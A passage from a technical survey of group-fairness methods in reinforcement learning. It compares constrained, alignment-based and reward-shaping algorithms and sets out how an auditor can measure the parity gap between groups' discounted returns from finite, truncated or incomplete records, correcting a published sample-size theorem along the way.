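The $\sqrt K$ term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The other term is the loss from the initial period with $\pi_0$ and doesn't depend on $K$. Both terms are larger when the margin between $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon$ is narrow. If the margin is below 1, halving it doubles the $\sqrt K$ term and quadruples the loss from the initial period.

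### What the guarantee costs

These constants are too large for practical use. Satija and colleagues tested the algorithm on River Swim, a chain of seven states with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end. One of the two groups moves much less reliably than the other. With $H = 10$, two actions, 20,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm multiplies each margin β by 141. The difference between $\varepsilon_0$ and ε is 1. If all estimates were equally precise, the algorithm would need about 700 million samples of every action in every state at each step before it could leave $\pi_0$.

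Satija and colleagues therefore multiplied the margins by 0.0003, which reduces the 700 million to about 60. The algorithm then left $\pi_0$ after about 200 episodes and broke the limit three times, just after leaving. A baseline that treated its estimates as exact broke it about 2,500 times. The smaller margins thus work well in this small problem, but they are a heuristic because the proof does not cover them.

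River Swim also shows how parity can hold back the better-off group. Without the constraint, the best returns are 0.42 for the unreliable group and 3.19 for the other. Since no policy can raise the unreliable group above 0.42, a tolerance of 1.1 limits the other group's return to 1.52, less than half its unconstrained best, without any gain for the unreliable group.

Parity lowered the best return much less in the lending example, where the bank's return fell from 13.64 to 13.58 with five steps and a tolerance of 0.11. The algorithm came close to zero violations whether 10, 50 or 90 percent of applicants belonged to the disadvantaged group.

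The paper's theory for groups of unequal size has a problem, however, because it multiplies each group's return by the group's share of the population before comparing the returns. Suppose A is 90 percent of applicants and B is 10 percent. Approving everyone for five steps gives each person five loans, but the weighted returns are 4.5 and 0.5, so a policy that treats everyone equally has a gap of 4. A policy that gives members of A half a loan each and members of B four and a half has a gap of zero. The weighted comparison therefore measures parity between the groups' totals rather than between their average members. The proof that no violations occur doesn't need this weighting, because the margins of error are valid however often each group turns up, though a rare group takes longer to learn about.

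*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* also proves guarantees for finite episodes, but its constraint limits the gap at each step. In its experiments, the method had smaller violations than the baselines at the same reward for the decision-maker.

### Extending the guarantee to discounted returns

Satija and colleagues prove the no-violation guarantee only for a finite horizon, but one can extend it to discounted returns by cutting the sum off after $T$ steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from step $T$ onwards adds between 0 and $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ to a group's return. The later steps can therefore change the gap by at most that amount, whatever the policy does there. The finite-horizon algorithm allows rewards to depend on the step, so one can run it with $H = T$, rewards $\gamma^t r$ and the stricter tolerance

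$$\varepsilon - \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Any policy that meets the stricter tolerance keeps the full discounted gap within ε. Approving everyone still works as the initial policy, since its gap is zero at every step. The regret bound also still holds, but relative to the best policy under the stricter tolerance.

To keep the cut-off part below 0.05, $T$ must be at least 51 at γ = 0.9 and 757 at γ = 0.99. The bound for the initial period grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 700,000. A proof designed for discounting would probably give a smaller bound, because the late rewards that cause this growth are tiny once discounted.

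The argument also requires each person to stay under one policy for all $T$ steps. A bank that updates its rule every month would have to let existing customers keep the rule they joined under. If it moves everyone to the new rule, a customer's return depends on a sequence of policies. Each policy may be fair from the starting states, but the sequence can still be unfair to customers who have already moved to other states. The earlier lender that passed at the start and failed ten steps later had the same problem, even though its policy never changed.

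### Updating a policy in small steps

For discounted returns, Satija and colleagues improve a neural network step by step, updating one group's policy at a time. Changing group A's policy doesn't affect group B's return, so the lender only has to predict the change in A's return.

The advantage $A^\pi(x,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $x$ and then follow π than to follow π from the beginning. If a group's policy changes from π to π′, its return changes by exactly

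$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d_{\pi'}(x)\sum_a \pi'(a \mid x)\,A^\pi(x,a).$$

The difficulty is $d_{\pi'}$, the discounted visitation under a policy that the lender hasn't tried yet. Proposition 4.1 of Satija and colleagues replaces it with $d_\pi$, which existing data can estimate, and bounds the resulting error by

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)(x)\big], \qquad \xi = \max_x\Big|\sum_a \pi'(a \mid x)\,A^\pi(x,a)\Big|.$$

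Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in state $x$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the scale of returns. The other appears because a changed decision can send people to different states for many steps afterwards, as in the standard bound for groups with different dynamics. The new gap differs from the predicted gap by at most this penalty. The proposition builds on constrained policy optimization, a method from 2017.

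The penalty is often far larger than the change it is meant to control. For example, suppose loans don't affect anyone's credit, and the earlier lender, which approves a share $q$ of B's applicants with poor credit, considers raising $q$ from 20 to 30 percent.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True increase in B's return | 0.5 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0.9 | 99 |
| Largest possible return | 10 | 100 |

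At γ = 0.9 the gap is 0.957 before the change and 0.457 after it. With a tolerance of 1, a lender that respected the penalty would still reject the change, because it could only be sure that the new gap is at most 1.357. The prediction is nevertheless exact here, because loans don't change where people go and $d_{\pi'}$ therefore equals $d_\pi$.

Smaller steps help because the penalty shrinks with the square of the step size, while the change itself shrinks only in proportion to it. The penalty falls below the true change when the step is under 5.6 percentage points at γ = 0.9, and under 0.5 points at γ = 0.99. A lender that took such small steps could get a guarantee for each one if it knew the advantages exactly. In practice it estimates them from samples, and at γ = 0.99 it would need hundreds of steps, with accurate estimates for each.

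Satija and colleagues' update rule limits the average distance between the old and new policies instead of including the penalty. This keeps the error small in typical cases but no longer guarantees that the gap stays within ε.

### The practical versions and their tests

Solving even this simplified update is expensive for a large network, so the paper tests two approximations. Both build on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that restrains how far each update moves the policy. FOC-PPO first works out what the best new policy would look like without a network,

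$$\pi'(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_l(x,a) - (\nu_1-\nu_2)\,A_r(x,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

and then trains the network to imitate it. $A_l$ and $A_r$ are the advantages for the decision-maker's and the people's reward, and λ controls the size of the step. The multipliers $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ act like the tax and subsidy described earlier. If the group is too far ahead, $\nu_1$ rises and makes actions that benefit its members less attractive. If it is too far behind, $\nu_2$ rises and does the opposite. Lagrangian-PPO puts the same multipliers directly into PPO's objective.

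Both versions adjust the multipliers according to the gap they have just measured. For a group that is ahead by $\Delta$, the update is

$$\nu_1 \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \nu_1 - \alpha(\varepsilon - \Delta)\},$$

up to a cap on $\nu_1$. The multiplier starts at zero and stays there until $\Delta$ exceeds ε. So the constraint has no effect on learning until the policy has already broken it, which is the reverse of the cautious finite-horizon algorithm. FOC-PPO does have approximate bounds on the worst violation. For the Lagrangian version, Satija and colleagues call this an open question.

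The first test used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The three groups were the standard robot, one with feet twice the size and one with ten times the friction. With a tolerance of 10,000, no policy's gap came near the limit, and both fair methods did about as well as plain PPO. With a tolerance of 1,000, plain PPO exceeded the limit but the fair methods did not. However, the published curves are smoothed averages over ten runs, which could hide short violations in single runs.

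The other test was a maze with a small and a large agent. Each step subtracts 0.05 from the return and reaching the goal adds 1, so a tolerance of 0.5 lets one group arrive about ten steps sooner than the other. Only the small agent fits through the nearer opening. Even a random policy gets the small agent to the goal faster, so there was no fair policy to start from, and all methods began with a large gap. FOC-PPO and Lagrangian-PPO later reduced the gap to the tolerance and kept it there.

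The methods of Satija and colleagues kept the gap between the two groups' returns within tolerance partly by holding the small agents back. In the maze, the small agents' returns dipped during training and recovered only when the large agents had learned to reach the goal consistently. Satija and colleagues do not report this delay for Half-Cheetah. They caution against using their methods where penalising the better-off group would be unsuitable.

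If the bank trains the policy in a simulator, the delay harms nobody, but fairness is also needed only at the end of training. If the bank learns from real applicants, fairness matters during training too, and the delay does harm because members of the better-off group go without loans while the algorithm learns how to serve the others.

A policy that is fair in training may also be less fair elsewhere. When Satija and colleagues trained with one random seed and tested with ten others, at tolerances of 500 for Half-Cheetah and 0.5 for the maze, the fair methods no longer fully met the limit, but they came much closer to it than plain PPO.

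### Aligning the groups' states

Following their bound, Chi and colleagues try to make the groups' visitation distributions more alike and rely on this to shrink the gap, without constraining the gap itself.

Chi and colleagues build on a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. Each group has its own smaller network, which converts a person's state into a list of features for the Q-network. Training alternates between improving the reward estimates and bringing the two groups' features closer together. To measure the distance between features, they tried both the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, which one can compute directly from samples. Each alignment step changes only the feature network of the group with the higher return, to avoid harming the worse-off group.

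Chi and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and book ratings from Book-Crossing. A simulated user receives 32 recommendations in a row, and the reward is the user's rating, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The groups were men and women or younger and older users, and one group was cut to a tenth of its size to simulate a minority. Most users have rated few items, so a statistical model filled in the missing ratings for MovieLens, and the Book-Crossing data was prepared in much the same way. The recommender therefore learned partly from predicted ratings.

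In all three settings, more frequent alignment reduced both the return gap and the overall return. Training was more stable with the maximum mean discrepancy than with the Wasserstein distance, and it produced slightly higher returns and slightly larger gaps. Constrained policy optimization, which Satija and colleagues later built on, failed to converge on this problem.

The user of this method can't set a particular tolerance. Changing how often the method aligns features changes the gap, but the user has to measure the result. The bound doesn't help, because it applies to the states people actually visit, whereas the method aligns learned features. In the example with two permanent states, feature networks that map both states to the same features would make the distance zero without changing the gap. Training the reward estimates discourages this, since the network can't predict two different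 rewards from identical features, but nothing rules it out.

The gap may also have narrowed through levelling down, where the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing. Alignment steps directly alter recommendations only for the better-off group, and the overall return fell along with the gap. Chi and colleagues don't plot each group's return separately, so their results don't show directly whether the worse-off group gained anything. Results over 32 steps also can't show much about lasting gaps, because at γ = 0.99 about 72 percent of the total weight falls after those steps.

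### Changing what the learner sees

Bisimulator, a method by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, changes the problem that the learning algorithm solves and leaves the algorithm itself alone. It corrects the reward and can also alter the observations, which in the lending simulation are the credit scores that the bank sees. There, Bisimulator learned to add more points when a member of the disadvantaged group repays and to subtract fewer after a default. It doesn't change the actual scores, so the chances of repayment are unaffected. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then maximises the corrected reward.

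The procedure is attractive because it doesn't require the bank's cooperation. A regulator could change the incentives and leave the bank to pursue its own profit. But there is no proof that the procedure converges, because the corrections and the policy depend on each other. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues describe this as an open research topic.

Their main comparison averages ten training runs. Among applicants who would have repaid, recall is the share who got a loan. The credit gap is the difference between the groups' final credit scores, on a seven-level scale. ELBERT-PO, the method of Xu and colleagues, equalises the ratio of supply to demand across groups.

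| Method | Bank's return | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group | Recall gap | Credit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that maximises profit | 3,671 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| Classifier with equal recall | 3,794 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 2.71 |
| PPO | 3,869 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 3.02 |
| Lagrangian-PPO | 3,440 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.28 |
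| Bisimulator with PPO | 3,583 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.24 |

The table doesn't report the return gap, which the bisimulation theorems bound. This matters most for Lagrangian-PPO, whose constraint is on returns, so its recall gap of 0.25 isn't evidence that it broke that constraint. Bisimulator and ELBERT-PO differ too little to rank, since the 95 percent intervals for the bank's return are ±54 for Bisimulator and ±101 for ELBERT-PO.

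Bisimulator's gap in loans can be roughly worked out from its recall. Every applicant in this simulation repays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. If the bank refuses a share ρ of a group's applications, then at least 0.3ρ of the group's applications are refusals of people who would have repaid. At most 0.9 of the applications come from people who would repay, so recall is at most $1-\rho/3$. A recall that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so ρ is at most 1.5 percent.

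Bisimulator learned to approve almost everyone. The groups' approval rates over the whole episode can differ by at most about 1.5 percentage points, so parity in the number of loans very nearly holds. But approving everyone takes no learning, and Satija and colleagues recommend it as a starting policy. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues don't include it among their baselines, so it is hard to tell what their method adds. Recall doesn't penalize this policy, because it ignores loans to people who default. The loss does show in the bank's return, which is 7 percent lower than with plain PPO.

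The reward in this simulation is the bank's, so Bisimulator narrows the gap between the bank's corrected profits from the two groups, not the gap between the groups' loans. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, object to measuring fairness by the decision-maker's utility. They say this goes wrong when that utility isn't aligned with the group's own, as in repeated lending. The two happen to be fairly well aligned in this simulation, where profit and credit scores move together.

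The classifiers give some evidence about levelling down. Equalising recall raised it from 0.32 to 0.73 for the disadvantaged group but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.83 for the advantaged one. Bisimulator and ELBERT-PO raised recall for both groups, which was possible because the simulated bank has no limit on how many people it can lend to.

In a harder version of the simulation, where repayment also depends on a hidden trait, conscientiousness, Bisimulator earned the bank 2,116 with no recall gap, while plain PPO earned 2,013 with a gap of 0.60. A fair policy can't earn more than the best policy overall, so PPO had failed to find the best one. In a simulation of college admissions, Bisimulator cut the recall gap from 0.78 to 0.00 at about the same return as PPO, while Lagrangian-PPO reduced it only to 0.34, with a much lower return. Bisimulator also closed the recall gap in a lending simulation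 with ten groups, where it compares every pair of groups.

### Many groups, several tasks and protection for the better-off

There are many more groups to compare when people can belong to several at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 1,024 cells. If a group can be defined by the values of one or more attributes, there are 59,048 groups besides the whole population, and about 1.7 billion pairs of them. Checking each attribute separately can miss gaps between cells. Suppose Black women and white men each get one loan, and Black men and white women get none. If the four cells are the same size, there is no gap between Black and white applicants or between women and men, but there is a gap of one loan between some cells. A larger group's return is an average over its cells, so if all cells' returns are within ε of each other, all larger groups' returns are too.

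The initial period of Satija and colleagues' algorithm grows with the fifth power of the number of groups, so the algorithm can't be used with a thousand groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) gives algorithms whose running time depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 11 for 59,048. They approximately solve a minimax problem, maximizing the lowest group reward, but don't limit the gap between groups. Lowering a better-off group's reward never improves this objective, so it gives no reason to level down.

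In the setting of *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, a bank might offer both mortgages and credit cards. A limit on the gap in the total number of loans would allow extra credit cards to make up for refused mortgages, while a separate limit for each product prevents this. Separate limits leave fewer policies to choose from, and a cautious learner would need an initial policy that is fair for every product.

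Blandin and Kash address levelling down directly. Their reward combines the decision-maker's utility, the groups' qualifications and the difference in qualifications between groups. They prove that, with suitable weights, their method respects a "no-harm" principle. A simple linear version shows why the weights matter. Suppose the learner maximises

$$U + w_1\,(p_A Q_A + p_B Q_B) - w_2\,|Q_A - Q_B|,$$

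where $U$ is the bank's utility, $Q_z$ is a group's average qualification and $p_z$ is its share of the population. If A is ahead, lowering $Q_A$ by one unit costs $w_1 p_A$ and gains $w_2$ from the smaller difference. Levelling down therefore doesn't pay, as long as it brings the bank no profit, when $w_2 < w_1 p_A$. For two groups of equal size, the weight on the difference has to be less than half the weight on qualifications. But with so small a weight, the learner may accept a difference above any given tolerance when closing it would cost the bank too much.

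## Measuring the gap from finite records

A discounted return adds up rewards over infinitely many steps, but an auditor has records of limited length from a limited number of people. Short records leave out later rewards, and a small sample can differ from its group by chance. If the auditor can bound both errors, finite data are enough to judge whether the gap is within tolerance. Returns, gaps and tolerances are normalised unless stated otherwise.

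The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix γ, the people's reward, the groups' starting distributions and the tolerance ε.
2. Choose a record length $T$ that leaves little weight on later steps.
3. Choose the number of records per group.
4. Estimate the signed gap and put an interval around it that allows for both errors.
5. Pass the lender if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, fail it if the whole interval lies outside that range, and otherwise collect more data.

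The auditor has to complete the first step before looking at the data, because a small change in γ or ε can reverse the verdict, as the running example showed. The gap also depends on the starting distributions. In that example at γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.196 if the records begin when customers join the bank and 0.25 if they cover long-standing customers.

### How long the records must be

Suppose each record covers steps 0 to $T-1$. On the normalised scale, the weights of the steps they miss add up to $\gamma^T$, so by the earlier argument about cutting off the sum, the gap changes by at most $\gamma^T R$. To keep this truncation error below $\eta$, the auditor needs

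$$T \ge \frac{\ln(R/\eta)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, $T$ is 44 at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. For an error of 0.01 on the unnormalised scale, $T$ rises to 66 and 917. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) divides by $1-\gamma$ instead of $\ln(1/\gamma)$, which is simpler, never makes $T$ too small, and here adds only two to five steps. Without discounting, rewards after the cut could still carry considerable weight, as *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) points out, so the records probably have to run to the end of the episode.

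Stopping at the effective horizon, $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is common but leaves out more than a third of the weight. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2023), in *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, note that collecting more records does not remove the resulting bias. In the running example at γ = 0.9, ten-step records give a gap of 0.109 instead of 0.196. With a tolerance of 0.15, the lender would pass with records of up to 16 steps and fail with longer ones.

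The gap measured from a short record can even favour the wrong group. The bank that lends only to A for five steps and only to B from then on has an infinite-horizon gap of 0.18 in B's favour, but the gap measured over the first ten steps is 0.17 in A's favour.

Dividing the truncated return by $1-\gamma^T$, the weight of the observed steps, is one way to try to correct for the missing steps. This amounts to assuming that later rewards resemble earlier ones. In the running example, the correction raises the ten-step estimate from 0.109 to 0.167, which is still too low because the gap keeps growing after step 10. Metelli and colleagues found that the correction can make the bias worse when a process settles very slowly.

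An auditor who also wants to measure the gap from a later step onwards needs records that are longer by that number of steps. At γ = 0.9, measuring the gap from step 10 requires records of 54 steps. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise extends its simulated episodes so that value estimates near the nominal end still include enough of the future.

### Stopping each record at random

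Random stopping avoids truncation error. After each step, the auditor ends the record with probability $1-\gamma$, and adds up the rewards without discounting them. The record includes step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total is the unnormalised discounted return, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ normalises it. As in the earlier reading, γ is the chance of continuing, but here the auditor ends the record independently of what happens to the person. *Parameter Critic* (2020) uses this method to extend a learning algorithm to infinite horizons and notes that the estimate has finite variance.

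The variance can be large, though. If everyone gets a loan at every step, everyone has the same discounted return, but the random total is the length of the record, which at γ = 0.9 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5.

Metelli and colleagues study two less noisy ways to use randomly stopped records. One keeps only the last reward of each record. A record stops at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is the weight of that step in the normalised return, so the average of these last rewards is unbiased. The other averages every reward in every record, which gives a small bias that shrinks with more data. The table gives the standard errors for group B in the running example, at γ = 0.9, when the auditor observes 10,000 steps in total.

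| Method | Average steps per record | Standard error of B's return |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, fixed length | 44 | 0.019 |
| Undiscounted sum, random stopping | 10 | 0.019 |
| Last reward only, random stopping | 10 | 0.016 |
| Average of all rewards, random stopping | 10 | 0.012 |

The advantage of using all the rewards grows with γ. With $N$ observed steps, the error bound for the last-reward method shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)}$, and the bound for the average of all rewards shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N(1-\beta\gamma)}$, where β is near 1 if the process settles slowly. For group B, β is 0.8, so at γ = 0.99, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 100 independent observations under the last-reward method and about 2,080 when all rewards are averaged. Metelli and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the second rate in general. In their simulations of small processes, averaging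 all rewards gave the smallest error in every setting they tried.

Random stopping still needs some long records. At γ = 0.99, about one record in a hundred runs past 459 steps. If the bank's data end there, the auditor has to cut those records short, which brings back some truncation error. The auditor can also reweight fixed-length records to test several discount factors, as long as $T$ is sufficient for the largest, whereas randomly stopped records suit only the γ used to stop them.

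### How many records are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random quantities can stray from its expected value. If the $i$-th quantity varies within a range of width $c_i$, then

$$\Pr\big(|S-\mathbb{E}[S]| \ge h\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2h^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

With $n$ records per group, the estimated gap is the average for A minus the average for B. Each record contributes its normalised return divided by $n$, which has a range of at most $R/n$. There are $2n$ records, so $\sum_i c_i^2 = 2R^2/n$ and the probability of an error of $h$ or more is at most $2\exp(-nh^2/R^2)$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

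$$n \ge \frac{R^2\ln 40}{h^2}.$$

For $R = 1$ and $h = 0.05$, this is 1,476 records per group. Halving the margin requires four times as many records. The calculation applies to fixed-length records and the last-reward method, but not to the undiscounted sum of rewards in a randomly stopped record, because that sum has no upper limit.

The margin of 0.05 covers only sampling error. Truncation can add an error of up to 0.01, which brings the total margin to 0.06. At a tolerance of 0.1, the lender then passes only if its estimated gap is at most 0.04 and fails only if the estimate is above 0.16. For the running example at γ = 0.9, a typical estimate is 0.193, with an interval from 0.133 to 0.253. The lender fails at a tolerance of 0.1, but the result is inconclusive at 0.2 because the interval contains 0.2. Keeping the total margin at 0.05 would take 2,306 records per group.

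Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which some people get the full reward at every step and others get nothing. People in the running example differ much less, because most move in and out of good credit. About 180 records per group would give the same margin under the usual normal approximation. An auditor can estimate this variation from the data, but the resulting guarantee is only approximate.

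Both calculations are valid only if the records are independent. A recession can lower many borrowers' credit at once, so 1,476 records from the same few years may contain far less information than 1,476 independent records.

### The theorem of Wen and colleagues

A lender searching for a fair policy can build the margin of error into the tolerance. The search algorithm of Wen and colleagues simulates $m$ records of $T$ steps for a policy and accepts it only if the estimated gap is at most $(1-\sigma)\varepsilon$, where σ is at most one half. Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an accepted policy satisfies parity with tolerance ε over the infinite horizon if

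$$m \ge \frac{32R\,(1-\gamma)\ln(4/\delta)}{\sigma\varepsilon^2}, \qquad T \ge \ln\frac{4R}{\sigma^2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

The 2019 preprint also included Theorem 4.3, which likewise tightened the tolerance so that fairness in a truncated problem would carry over to the infinite-horizon problem. The later version omits this theorem.

The proof, in Appendix D, allows each group a truncation error of $\sigma\varepsilon/4$ and a sampling error of the same size. For two groups, these errors add up to $\sigma\varepsilon$, so a policy with an estimated gap of $(1-\sigma)\varepsilon$ has a true gap of at most $\varepsilon$. This reasoning is sound, but the printed values of $T$ and $m$ don't follow from it.

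For the truncation error, the proof needs $\gamma^T R/(1-\gamma) \le \sigma\varepsilon/4$, which means

$$T \ge \frac{1}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{4R}{\sigma\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

The theorem omits the factor $1/\ln(1/\gamma)$ in both versions of the paper. The factor is about 9.5 at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 at γ = 0.99, and omitting it is harmless only when γ is below about 0.37. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) includes the factor in its truncation bounds. The theorem also has $\sigma^2$ in place of σ, which makes $T$ slightly longer than necessary.

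For $R = 1$, ε = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the printed formula gives 10 steps, but the proof requires 895. After 10 steps, 90 percent of the weight remains. Over those steps, the lender in the running example has an apparent normalised gap of 0.018, so it would pass even the tightened tolerance of 0.05, although its true gap is 0.244.

The printed sample size has two errors. The proof's own inequality puts $1-\gamma$ in the denominator and squares σ, whereas the theorem has $1-\gamma$ in the numerator and σ unsquared. As a result, the printed number of records falls as γ approaches 1, although unnormalised returns vary more when γ is larger. The proof also forgets to square the range of the returns when it applies Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the correct condition is

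$$m \ge \frac{8R^2\ln(4/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the same values and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives 281 records, the proof's inequality gives 5.6 million and the corrected condition gives 140 million.

The last number is so large because the proof uses unnormalised returns, for which a tolerance of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a normalised tolerance of 0.001. Wen and colleagues define parity on the normalised scale, where the same argument requires 437 steps and 14,023 records per group. The printed values are therefore too small on either scale. Bounding the error in the gap directly, instead of bounding each group's error separately, reduces the number of records to 2,306, each 459 steps long.

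Tightening the tolerance still works once these mistakes in the theorem are corrected. Whether they affect the paper's loan simulation depends on the discount factor γ, which isn't in the list of parameters. The simulation used $T = 50$, so the steps after the cut would carry 0.5 percent of the weight at γ = 0.9 and 61 percent at γ = 0.99.

### Small groups and missing people

The smaller group limits the precision of the whole comparison. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ records, the 95 percent margin from Hoeffding's inequality is

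$$h = R\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}.$$

If the bank has only 100 customers from group B, the margin is at least 0.136, however many it has from A. A margin of 0.05 requires at least 738 records from B. Banks often have less data on minorities, as Wen and colleagues note, so parity may be hardest to check for the groups it is meant to protect. The regulator must then decide who bears the burden of proof. Small groups get little protection if an undecided case counts as a pass. If it counts as a failure, a bank with few minority customers may be unable to pass even when it treats everyone alike.

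Small samples also exaggerate gaps when the auditor reports only their absolute size. Suppose two groups of 25 people both have group B's dynamics in the running example. Their true gap is zero, but at γ = 0.9 the absolute difference between their average returns will typically be about 0.06. Reporting the signed difference with its interval shows that a gap of this size could be due to chance.

The bank's own decisions can leave some rewards missing from the records. If the people's reward is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, the records contain everything the auditor needs. But if the reward depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, the bank can observe it only for the loans it granted.

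People who leave cause a larger problem. When someone's record breaks off before step $\tau$, the missing part of their return can be anything from 0 to $\gamma^\tau R$. If 1 percent of a group leaves after each step, the average weight of the missing steps is

$$\frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1-0.99\,\gamma},$$

or 8 percent at γ = 0.9 and 50 percent at γ = 0.99. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If people who leave get nothing more from the bank, the auditor can enter zeros for the missing steps, and the uncertainty disappears. But if they left for a better lender and the people's reward includes loans from anyone, zeros would understate their return.

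Dropping the incomplete records is worse, because it can reverse the result. Suppose that, in the running example, members of group B leave for good the first time the bank refuses them, while members of A stay and wait for their credit to recover. Every complete record from B then shows a loan at every step, so at γ = 0.9 group B appears ahead by about 0.30. If the steps after someone leaves are counted as zeros, B's return is 0.26 and A's is 0.70, which puts A ahead by 0.43.

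Records can also be short because the customer joined recently. These short records are less of a problem if new customers resemble earlier ones and the bank hasn't changed its policy. The auditor can estimate the gap at each step from everyone who joined early enough to have reached that step, then discount the estimates and add them up. The estimates for later steps use data from fewer people, but discounting gives them less weight.
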